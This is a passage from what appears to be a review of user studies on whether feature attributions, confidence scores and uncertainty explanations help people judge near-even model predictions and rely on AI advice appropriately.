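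This helps to explain a result that puzzled Zhang and colleagues. Participants relied on the model more when it showed higher confidence, but seeing the confidence did not make their final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When they kept their own answer on a near-even case, both their answer and the model's were poor guesses. Even participants who knew that the model lacked marital status, the most important attribute, did not do significantly better.

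Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot deceptive text with help from a model that was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. Explanations made participants accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Their accuracy rose because the model was much more accurate than they were, not because they had learned when to doubt it.

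In practice, someone who recognises a near-even prediction may have better options than choosing a class. A doctor can order another test, and a lender can pass the application to a colleague. The income experiments offered no such option, so they could not show whether a display would lead people to take it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and Yin (2021) argued in *Are Explanations Helpful?* that a good explanation should help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. They studied these aims in a much larger experiment with two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject.

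Each participant judged 32 cases, some with high model confidence and some with low. They gave an initial prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then gave a final one. The explanations were of four types:

- feature importance, which ranks the features for the model as a whole
- feature contribution, the ordinary attribution for a single prediction
- similar cases from the data
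- counterfactuals

If participants were split equally among the versions and a control group, each version had about 156 people in the first task and 112 in the second. That is more than ten times as many as in Zhang and colleagues' chart group.

The results depended heavily on the task. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations met none of the three aims when people knew little about the subject. On the more familiar task, feature contributions met more of the aims than the other types, and counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. A longer version from 2022, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and a second, more complex type of model. Feature contributions kept their advantage on the familiar task even with the complex model.

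These findings are more favourable to attributions than those of Zhang and colleagues, and they are based on far more participants. They also fit the idea that readers judge explanations by whether the reasons make sense, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Someone with an opinion about why people reoffend can question a model's reasons, but most people have no opinion about which soil suits a spruce.

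However, an explanation can meet more of the three aims without revealing that a probability is near even. Wang and Yin sorted trust into appropriate trust, undertrust and overtrust. If attributions help people reject mistakes the model makes with high confidence, appropriate trust can improve even though nobody has become better at recognising a 52% prediction. Understanding the model is also separate from recognising its uncertainty. In Papantonis and Belle's summary of the study, local explanations improved people's objective understanding of the model, while global ones improved how well people thought they understood it.

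### Bars next to a stated confidence

If people don't reliably work out the model's confidence from attributions, a designer can show both. Papantonis and Belle tested this with a new version of the income task, in which they doubled the threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. They recruited 112 participants (120 by the abstract's count) and gave each of four groups more information than the last:

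1. the model's prediction
2. the prediction and its confidence
3. both of these and the model's recall for each class, which is the share of that class it correctly identifies
4. all of the above and SHAP charts, one for the case and one for the whole model

Each participant judged 16 cases. The model's confidence was below 65% in half of them and above 80% in the other half. After each case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the model.

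In the second group, self-rated reliance was 19% higher when the model was confident. In the other three groups, it barely changed with the model's confidence. This is unsurprising for the group that saw only predictions, but the third and fourth groups could see the model's confidence.

The effect of the confidence figure had already disappeared in the third group, which saw no charts, so distraction by the charts does not explain why it disappeared. The class recall figures may have confused participants or made them discount the confidence figure. The experiment suggests that a confidence figure can lose its influence when it appears with other numbers. It does not show whether attributions alone convey confidence, since no group saw charts without the figure.

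The charts helped people understand the model. In a test at the end, the fourth group was better at identifying important features, choosing changes that would alter the prediction, and predicting the model's output. Members of this group had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts, so they may have been more capable to begin with. None of these tasks required knowing the model's confidence, because a person can correctly predict the model's class without knowing whether its probability was 52% or 95%.

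Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, also studied displays that included the model's confidence. They reanalysed two of their earlier experiments on approving loans and screening job applicants, with 242 participants in total. They compared people who saw local attributions with people who saw more general explanations, such as rules.

When the model was right, participants' odds of being right were nearly three times as high when its confidence was high than when it was low. Local explanations multiplied the odds by 1.46 compared with general ones. But with two possible answers, being right when the model is right is the same as agreeing with it. The local explanations had about the same effect at low and high confidence (p = .73 for the difference), so they seem to have made people more willing to accept correct predictions in general, which is useful but isn't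 calibrated reliance.

Cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence are a better test of whether people were cautious. In these cases, the effect of local explanations depended on need for cognition, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Compared with general explanations, local ones cut the odds of copying the model's mistake by 61% among people low in the trait but roughly doubled them among people high in it. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete reasons helped less analytical readers resist the model's mistakes, while more analytical readers used the reasons to convince themselves that the model was right.

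The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The analysis used only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two kinds of reader was barely significant (p = .041). The reduction among readers low in the trait was not significant on its own (p = .10). The paper also reports inconsistent rates of copying the mistakes. Its text gives a rate of about 28% for readers low in the trait who saw general explanations, but the coefficients in its table imply about 81% for such readers in the hiring task. The effects have the same direction in both versions, so the finding is best treated as a warning that an average over all readers can hide opposite reactions.

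### Feeling surer without being right more often

In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues ran two experiments, one on handwritten digits with 659 participants and one on the sentiment of reviews with 665. They compared three kinds of explanation: inductive, which generalises from particular instances; deductive, which applies a general rule; and abductive, which gives the account that best fits the evidence. Inductive explanations were the most persuasive and led people to rely too much on the model, even when it was wrong. The effects of the other two depended on the task and on how uncertain the model was.

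Participants were usually overconfident about their own choices, especially with text. In both tasks, they said they relied mainly on the digit or review, and less on the prediction or explanation. Someone who sees a scrawled digit may not need an attribution to know it could be a 4 or a 9. Tables of attributes offer less help, since a row of ordinary values does not look ambiguous.

The experiments varied a kind of model uncertainty that differs from closeness to 50%. Cau and colleagues ran each network many times with some units randomly switched off, and measured the entropy of the results. They call this epistemic uncertainty, but if they took the entropy of the average prediction, it also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so their uncertain cases may be a mixture of the two.

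*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They chose an answer, saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could revise their choice after each step. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few lines of text from a language model.

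| | Before any help | After the model's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Reader's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the model's answer, but no more confident. When they then saw the explanation, their confidence rose slightly (p = .010) and their accuracy did not improve (p = .960). Because the explanation always came last, some of the rise in confidence might have come from looking at the puzzle again. A control group that got a third look without an explanation would have shown whether it did.

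Neither type of explanation was likely to reveal that a decision was close. For the heatmaps, Cohen and colleagues covered one part of the image at a time and recorded how much the score of the model's answer changed, ignoring whether it rose or fell. They then rescaled each map from 0 to 1. The maps therefore could not show which evidence opposed the answer or how strong the evidence was overall. For the text explanations, they asked the language model to explain its best choice, which encourages a one-sided argument.

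In a second experiment, 100 participants solved ten puzzles each, either alone or with one of four kinds of help. The model was right on six of the ten. When it was wrong, participants who saw text explanations found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, while those who saw the model's probabilities for all the answers found it 37.5% of the time. The difference across the four kinds of help narrowly missed significance (p = .055), and nothing added to the model's answer made people significantly more accurate than seeing the answer alone.

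The researchers then applied a simple rule to the answers of the group that had seen the probabilities. The rule took the model's answer if the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the participant's. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants, so seeing the two probabilities was apparently not enough for them to make the best use of the gap. However, the researchers only calculated the rule's accuracy after the fact, and nobody has shown that it would do as well with new participants.

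Explanations helped much more in a third experiment, on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Text explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, from 48.5% with the model's answer alone, and helped people find the right answer when the model was wrong. Showing the model's probabilities did not help (47.0%). They were often very high for wrong answers, so they were a poor guide to when the model was mistaken. In the income experiments, the benefit of stating a model's confidence depended on good calibration.

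### Unsure readers and undecided models

People's own certainty strongly influences whether they follow a model. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, when a student's first answer differed from the model's, 81.8% of the least sure students adopted the model's answer, compared with 35.9% of the surest. Papantonis and Belle found that self-rated reliance fell by about 13% when participants were sure of their own answer, but rose by only about 5% when the model was confident.

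This could be a problem near the boundary, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Readers may then rely on the model when it is least likely to be right. In the income experiments, people who saw no confidence figure switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence. They did not switch more often at low confidence, but they were also no more careful when the model was nearly guessing.

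### How close to 50% the cases were

"Low confidence" means something different in each of these studies.

| Study | Least confident cases | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 50% to 60% | Switching, agreement, accuracy |
| Wang and Yin | A general "low" category | Understanding, awareness of uncertainty, calibrated trust |
| Cau and colleagues | High entropy over repeated runs | Accuracy, agreement, which information people used |
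| Papantonis and Belle | Below 65% | Accuracy, self-rated reliance, understanding, trust |
| Cau and Spano, hiring | Below 55% | Accuracy, copying of mistakes |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Entropy-based score below 44.3 out of 100 | Accuracy, copying of mistakes |
| Cohen and colleagues | Not varied | Accuracy, reader's confidence, recovery from mistakes |

In the loan study, Cau and Spano computed the model's confidence from entropy and counted the lowest quarter of the scores as low. If the score is 100 minus the entropy as a percentage of its maximum, then a score of 44.3 corresponds to a probability of about 87%. The low-confidence group could therefore have included a prediction that most people would consider fairly firm.

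Only two of the studies separated out cases within ten points of an even split. In one, the hiring task, participants saw the model's confidence alongside the explanation, so they did not have to infer it. The only remaining evidence is the 72 trials that Zhang and colleagues' nine participants completed in the lowest confidence band. Those trials were chosen by confidence alone, so they may mix conflict cases with weak-evidence cases. The idea that uncertain predictions look ambivalent is most plausible for weak-evidence cases, but none of these experiments tested the two kinds of case separately.

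## Whether showing the rival class or the source of the doubt helps

If people can't tell from a list of attributions that a model is nearly evenly split between two classes, a designer can show the uncertainty directly. The designer can present the case for the rival class, explain the source of the model's uncertainty, or mark the uncertain parts of an answer. Any of these might make readers doubt the model without helping them choose the right answer, and experiments often measure only one of these effects.

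### The case for both classes

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared explanations of one class with explanations of two. They picked cases on which the model and unaided people would be about equally accurate, so an explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad could make a person and the model together more accurate than either alone. They thought earlier studies had been too easy a test. In most of them, including Lai and Tan's work on deceptive text, the model was much more accurate than people, who could improve just by following it more often.

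The experiment had 1,626 participants and three tasks. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, people judged whether each review was mostly positive. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each task, and unaided people in a pilot study had been right on 87% (beer) and 85% (books). The third task used 20 questions from the American law school admission test, on which the model scored 65% and people 67%. Participants learned the right answer after each review. They earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they could not reach by copying the model.

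A control group worked alone. The other groups, of around 100 people each, saw the model's answer in one of these displays:

- **Confidence only:** the answer and the model's confidence.
- **One-sided:** the same, plus an explanation of the predicted class.
- **Two-sided:** the same, plus explanations of the two most probable classes.
- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the model's confidence was above a threshold, and two-sided below it.

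For the reviews, the explanations were feature attributions. The display highlighted the words LIME found most influential, each in the colour of the class it supported. Another group saw an adaptive display with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, in case LIME's choices made the explanations less useful.

The law school explanations were arguments of a sentence or two, not attributions. A researcher condensed the arguments for the right answers from a test preparation book and made up those for the wrong ones. The arguments could help someone think about the question, but they contained no information about how the model had reached its answer.

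On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence. The model alone was right 84% of the time. With one-sided highlights, people were right 88% of the time. The table shows the p-values for the differences in accuracy, and none is close to significant.

| Comparison | Beer | Books | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|
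| One-sided and confidence only | .24 | .22 | .64 |
| One-sided and two-sided | .40 | .42 | .68 |
| Adaptive and confidence only | .31 | .28 | .87 |
| Adaptive with hand-picked phrases and with LIME | .19 | .43 | not tested |

The averages combine effects in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, one-sided explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, one-sided highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants soon learned to rely less on the model.

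When the model's confidence was low, people agreed with it less often with the adaptive display than with one-sided explanations, as the display's designers intended. Bansal and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and the display did not make the final answers significantly more accurate.

### Why more doubt did not mean better answers

The makeup of the review tasks helps explain this. In each task of 50 reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews on which it was most confident and 18 of the 25 on which it was least confident.

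Suppose a reader follows the model on 15 of the low-confidence reviews and rejects its answer on the other ten. With two classes, rejecting one answer means choosing the other. If the reader picks the ten at random, on average 7.2 of the rejected answers are right and 2.8 are wrong, so the reader's score falls from 18 to 13.6. If the ten include all seven mistakes, the score rises to 22. The reader agrees with the model equally often in both cases, so you can't tell from a lower rate of agreement whether a display helped.

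Rejecting an answer helps only if it is more likely wrong than right. The adaptive display gave people reason to doubt every low-confidence answer, but 72% of those answers were right, so people still had to work out which reviews the model had misclassified. Bansal and colleagues make the same point and add that people also had to catch the model's high-confidence mistakes, for which the display offered no opposing evidence.

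Near the boundary, readers who doubt the model's prediction lose almost no accuracy, but they gain none either unless they have information the model lacks. If a calibrated model gives its prediction a 52% chance of being right, someone who would be right on 70% of such cases unaided would get 18 more right in every 100 by ignoring the model than by following it.

### How low the low confidence was

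Bansal and colleagues did not specifically test near-boundary cases. They set the adaptive threshold at the model's median confidence, 89.2% for beer reviews and 88.9% for books, so a prediction with 88% confidence counted as low. Some predictions were much less certain, such as one book review at 62.7%, but the results do not separate them from the rest.

They also removed ambiguous reviews, because nobody can score an answer when the right one is unclear. This was reasonable, but it probably excluded many reviews whose evidence really was balanced. The remaining low-confidence reviews were mostly ones that a person could judge even though the model struggled. That should have made it easier for people to correct the model, so it is more striking that the explanations didn't help.

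Every group that had the model's help also saw its confidence score, so the experiment shows only that explanations added little or nothing beyond that score. It doesn't show whether highlights for both classes could have conveyed the model's doubt to someone who hadn't seen the score.

Participants also described how they had used the model. Of the 409 answers analysed, 90 mentioned its confidence, and the proportion was similar with and without explanations. Twenty-four people said they trusted the model less when its confidence fell below a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. But 54 said they had gone with the model when they couldn't decide for themselves, much like the least sure students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

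### Explaining why the model is unsure

The case for the rival class shows which other answer is possible, but not why the model is uncertain. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) explained the confidence score itself, using examples or a chart to show people how the score would change if the input were different. In the invented loan model, this kind of explanation could show that applicant A's probability of approval would rise from 52.5% to 67% if debt no longer counted against them.

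Both versions improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, compared with no explanation. Better understanding is useful, but more trust is not obviously a benefit when the predicted probability is 52%. Neither measure shows whether people would make better decisions.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, attribute uncertainty to individual features. Their network compresses an input into a short code and uses that code both to predict the diagnosis and to reconstruct the input. Large reconstruction errors suggest that the input is unlike the training data. The uncertainty of feature $j$ is

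$$u_j = |x_j - \hat{x}_j|\,\omega_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstructed value and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of the total importance for the prediction. The total uncertainty is the sum over all features, so a badly reconstructed feature counts for little if the prediction hardly depends on it.

In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which smoking accounted for 0.48. An oncologist who saw this said a yes or no was not enough, and a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked. This is the best argument for explaining the source of a model's doubt, because the explanation can direct the reader to information that might settle the question. But it is only one example, and the paper does not report whether the extra information would have corrected the prediction.

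In the paper's small user study, five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each with the model's prediction and uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation of the uncertainty and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, even though they could see the score. The explanations tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions with low uncertainty and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved calibrated trust.

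The evidence for this is thin. Each type of case produced only 15 responses, nobody asked the experts for a new diagnosis, and the paper describes no comparison group that took a second look without an explanation. In the cases where confidence moved the right way, the score had already pointed that way, so the experts may simply have given the score more weight the second time.

Results were mixed in the remaining cases, where the prediction was wrong and the uncertainty low. In four responses, experts reported greater confidence in the wrong prediction, each time because the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. So an explanation of uncertainty can reassure people just because it matches their own views, much as an ordinary attribution can when its top feature looks sensible.

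The method may also miss near-even predictions. A blood cell midway between two types could be easy to reconstruct if it looks much like others in the training data. Its estimated uncertainty would then be close to zero even if the classifier gave each type 50%.

### Explanations of uncertainty in words

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that used prose explanations instead of feature attributions. The 208 participants assessed eight factual claims with the help of a language model, which gave a true-or-false verdict and a certainty score. For each claim, they chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

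One group read explanations of the model's uncertainty, which described how agreements and conflicts between passages of the evidence had affected its certainty. A second group read explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. Everyone could open the two evidence documents the verdict was based on.

| Share of cases in which people used the verdict | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
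|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Verdict incorrect | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

Of the three groups, people who read about the model's uncertainty used its incorrect verdicts least often, but they also used its correct ones least often. These differences were not significant (p = .164), and the type of explanation had no observed effect on readers' confidence or trust. The certainty score did affect use, with people across the groups using 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones (p < .001).

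The score may not have helped them avoid mistakes, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the model was wrong as often at high certainty as at low. Anyone who went by the score alone would have rejected as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones. People probably used the evidence to tell the two apart. They reported using it in 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 31.0% for the certainty score.

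Explanations may have made some of this checking seem unnecessary. Participants without an explanation opened all the evidence documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% for those who read about the uncertainty and 57% for those who read about the verdict. The group without explanations rejected incorrect verdicts about as well as the others, so Warren and colleagues suggest that reading the evidence made up for the missing explanation.

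Letting participants choose "do more research" is a good way to measure doubt, and more realistic than forcing them to choose between two classes. But the trial ended with that choice, so the experiment shows how often people held back, but it doesn't show how often they would have found the right answer afterwards.

The certainty scores are also hard to compare with class probabilities. One verdict of "false" had a certainty of 31%, although the predicted class must have a probability of at least 50% when there are only two classes. The researchers derived certainty from entropy. If they subtracted the entropy in bits from 1, a certainty of 31% corresponds to a probability of about 82%, and their 50% cutoff between low and high certainty corresponds to about 89%. A verdict could then count as uncertain even though its probability was far above 50%.

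### Marking the uncertain parts

A long answer can be reliable in some places and doubtful in others, so one score for the whole answer may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing one of two answers.

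A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain. All three displays described the model's output rather than the influence of its input, so none was a feature attribution.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the model | Accuracy | Reader's confidence (1 to 5) |
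|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the model more. Their agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed because the model gave four right answers and four wrong ones, so the two increases nearly cancelled out.

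Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks provide "local reassurance". When some words are marked red, readers may assume the rest have been checked. The shading is also a poor guide to truth, because it measures the probability the model gave each word. If the model splits its probability between "doctor" and "physician", each gets a middling value even though the meaning is the same. The model can also give high probability to every word of a false statement.

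The diagram of reasoning steps had a different drawback. People who saw it were less sure of their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty, yet they did less of the checking most likely to resolve their doubt. They followed links in 32% of cases, compared with 56%, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. They may have felt that studying the diagram was a form of checking.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the level of detail, because the displays also looked very different and measured uncertainty in different ways. The percentages for the whole answer and for the reasoning steps came from prompting the model for its confidence, while the shading came from word probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as a fair reflection of how such systems work, and I agree, but measuring or drawing uncertainty differently at the same level of detail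 might have had another effect.

### Uncertain measurements in an attribution chart

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, did mark uncertainty on feature attributions. Their subject was unreliable measurements, such as a temperature reading that a gust of wind has disturbed. In their version of LIME, a feature's attribution is its weight times its value, so a measurement of $x \pm \epsilon$ leads to an attribution of

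$$w(x \pm \epsilon).$$

If a feature has a weight of 0.5, a measurement of 10 ± 1 gives it an attribution of 5 ± 0.5. One display drew this range on the feature's bar. Another suppressed the uncertainty by penalizing features with unreliable measurements when fitting LIME's linear model. This shrinks their attributions and shifts some of the weight to other features. In an explanation of a wine's quality score, alcohol's attribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3, while sulphur dioxide's rose from +0.9 to +1.4. A combined design suppressed some of the uncertainty and showed the rest.

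In the user tests, showing the ranges improved people's understanding and trust, but they took longer and did not make better decisions. Suppressing the uncertainty raised their trust, confidence and decision quality. For people who had to act on the explanation, more stable reasons seem to have been more useful than a warning that the reasons were unstable.

But suppression can give a false impression of the model. If the penalty applies only to the explanation, the prediction depends on the alcohol measurement as much as before, even though its bar is now half as long. Wang, Zhang and Lim reduce this problem by telling users about the change and letting them switch back to the original chart. They also propose adding the penalty to the model's training, so that the model itself depends less on unreliable features.

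Neither display shows when a prediction is nearly even. If applicant A's income and debts are known exactly, there is no range to draw and nothing to suppress, so the chart looks like an ordinary one.

### Simply showing the probability

A stated probability is hard for any of these designs to improve on, because it takes up almost no space and people can read it without training. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, adding an explanation to the probability did not significantly improve people's decisions. However, the probability alone did not make Zhang and colleagues' participants more accurate either.

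Like the other displays, a probability can show readers when to be careful but not which answer is right. It is also useful only if it is calibrated. The language model that classified the reviews for Bansal and colleagues gave poorly calibrated scores, which they corrected before showing them to anyone. Villavicencio and colleagues left their scores uncorrected to reflect current systems, and they name overconfident scores as one possible reason none of their displays improved accuracy.

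Miscalibration can badly mislead a reader who relies on a confidence cut-off. Suppose someone follows the sensible rule of accepting any prediction above 85%, and the model assigns 90% confidence to 100 cases. The reader accepts about ten mistakes if the model is calibrated, but 48 if it is right on only 52 of those cases. In the second situation, the cases are as uncertain as any near the boundary, but the displayed confidence makes them look far from it. An underconfident model leads the reader to waste effort on reliable predictions.

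*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that miscalibrated confidence scores made people worse at judging when to rely on the model, and their decisions suffered. People also had trouble detecting the miscalibration, which is understandable, since they saw the predictions one at a time. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the model was. This helped them notice the problem, but those with a badly calibrated model then trusted it too little, and their decisions were no better.

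Even a calibrated confidence score can mislead if the display changes what it measures. For the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the model's confidence so that the two leading answers summed to 100%. If the model gave the four answers 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, the display would show about 52% for the first. That correctly shows a near tie between the top two, but the first answer has only a 30% chance of being right.

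Correcting the probability can also make it inconsistent with the explanation beside it. Suppose a model's baseline and attributions sum to log-odds of 2.5, or 92%, but calibration lowers the displayed probability to 75%. A reader who adds up the baseline and attributions will still get 92%. To keep the two consistent, the designer has to explain the corrected probability, as Calibrated Explanations does.
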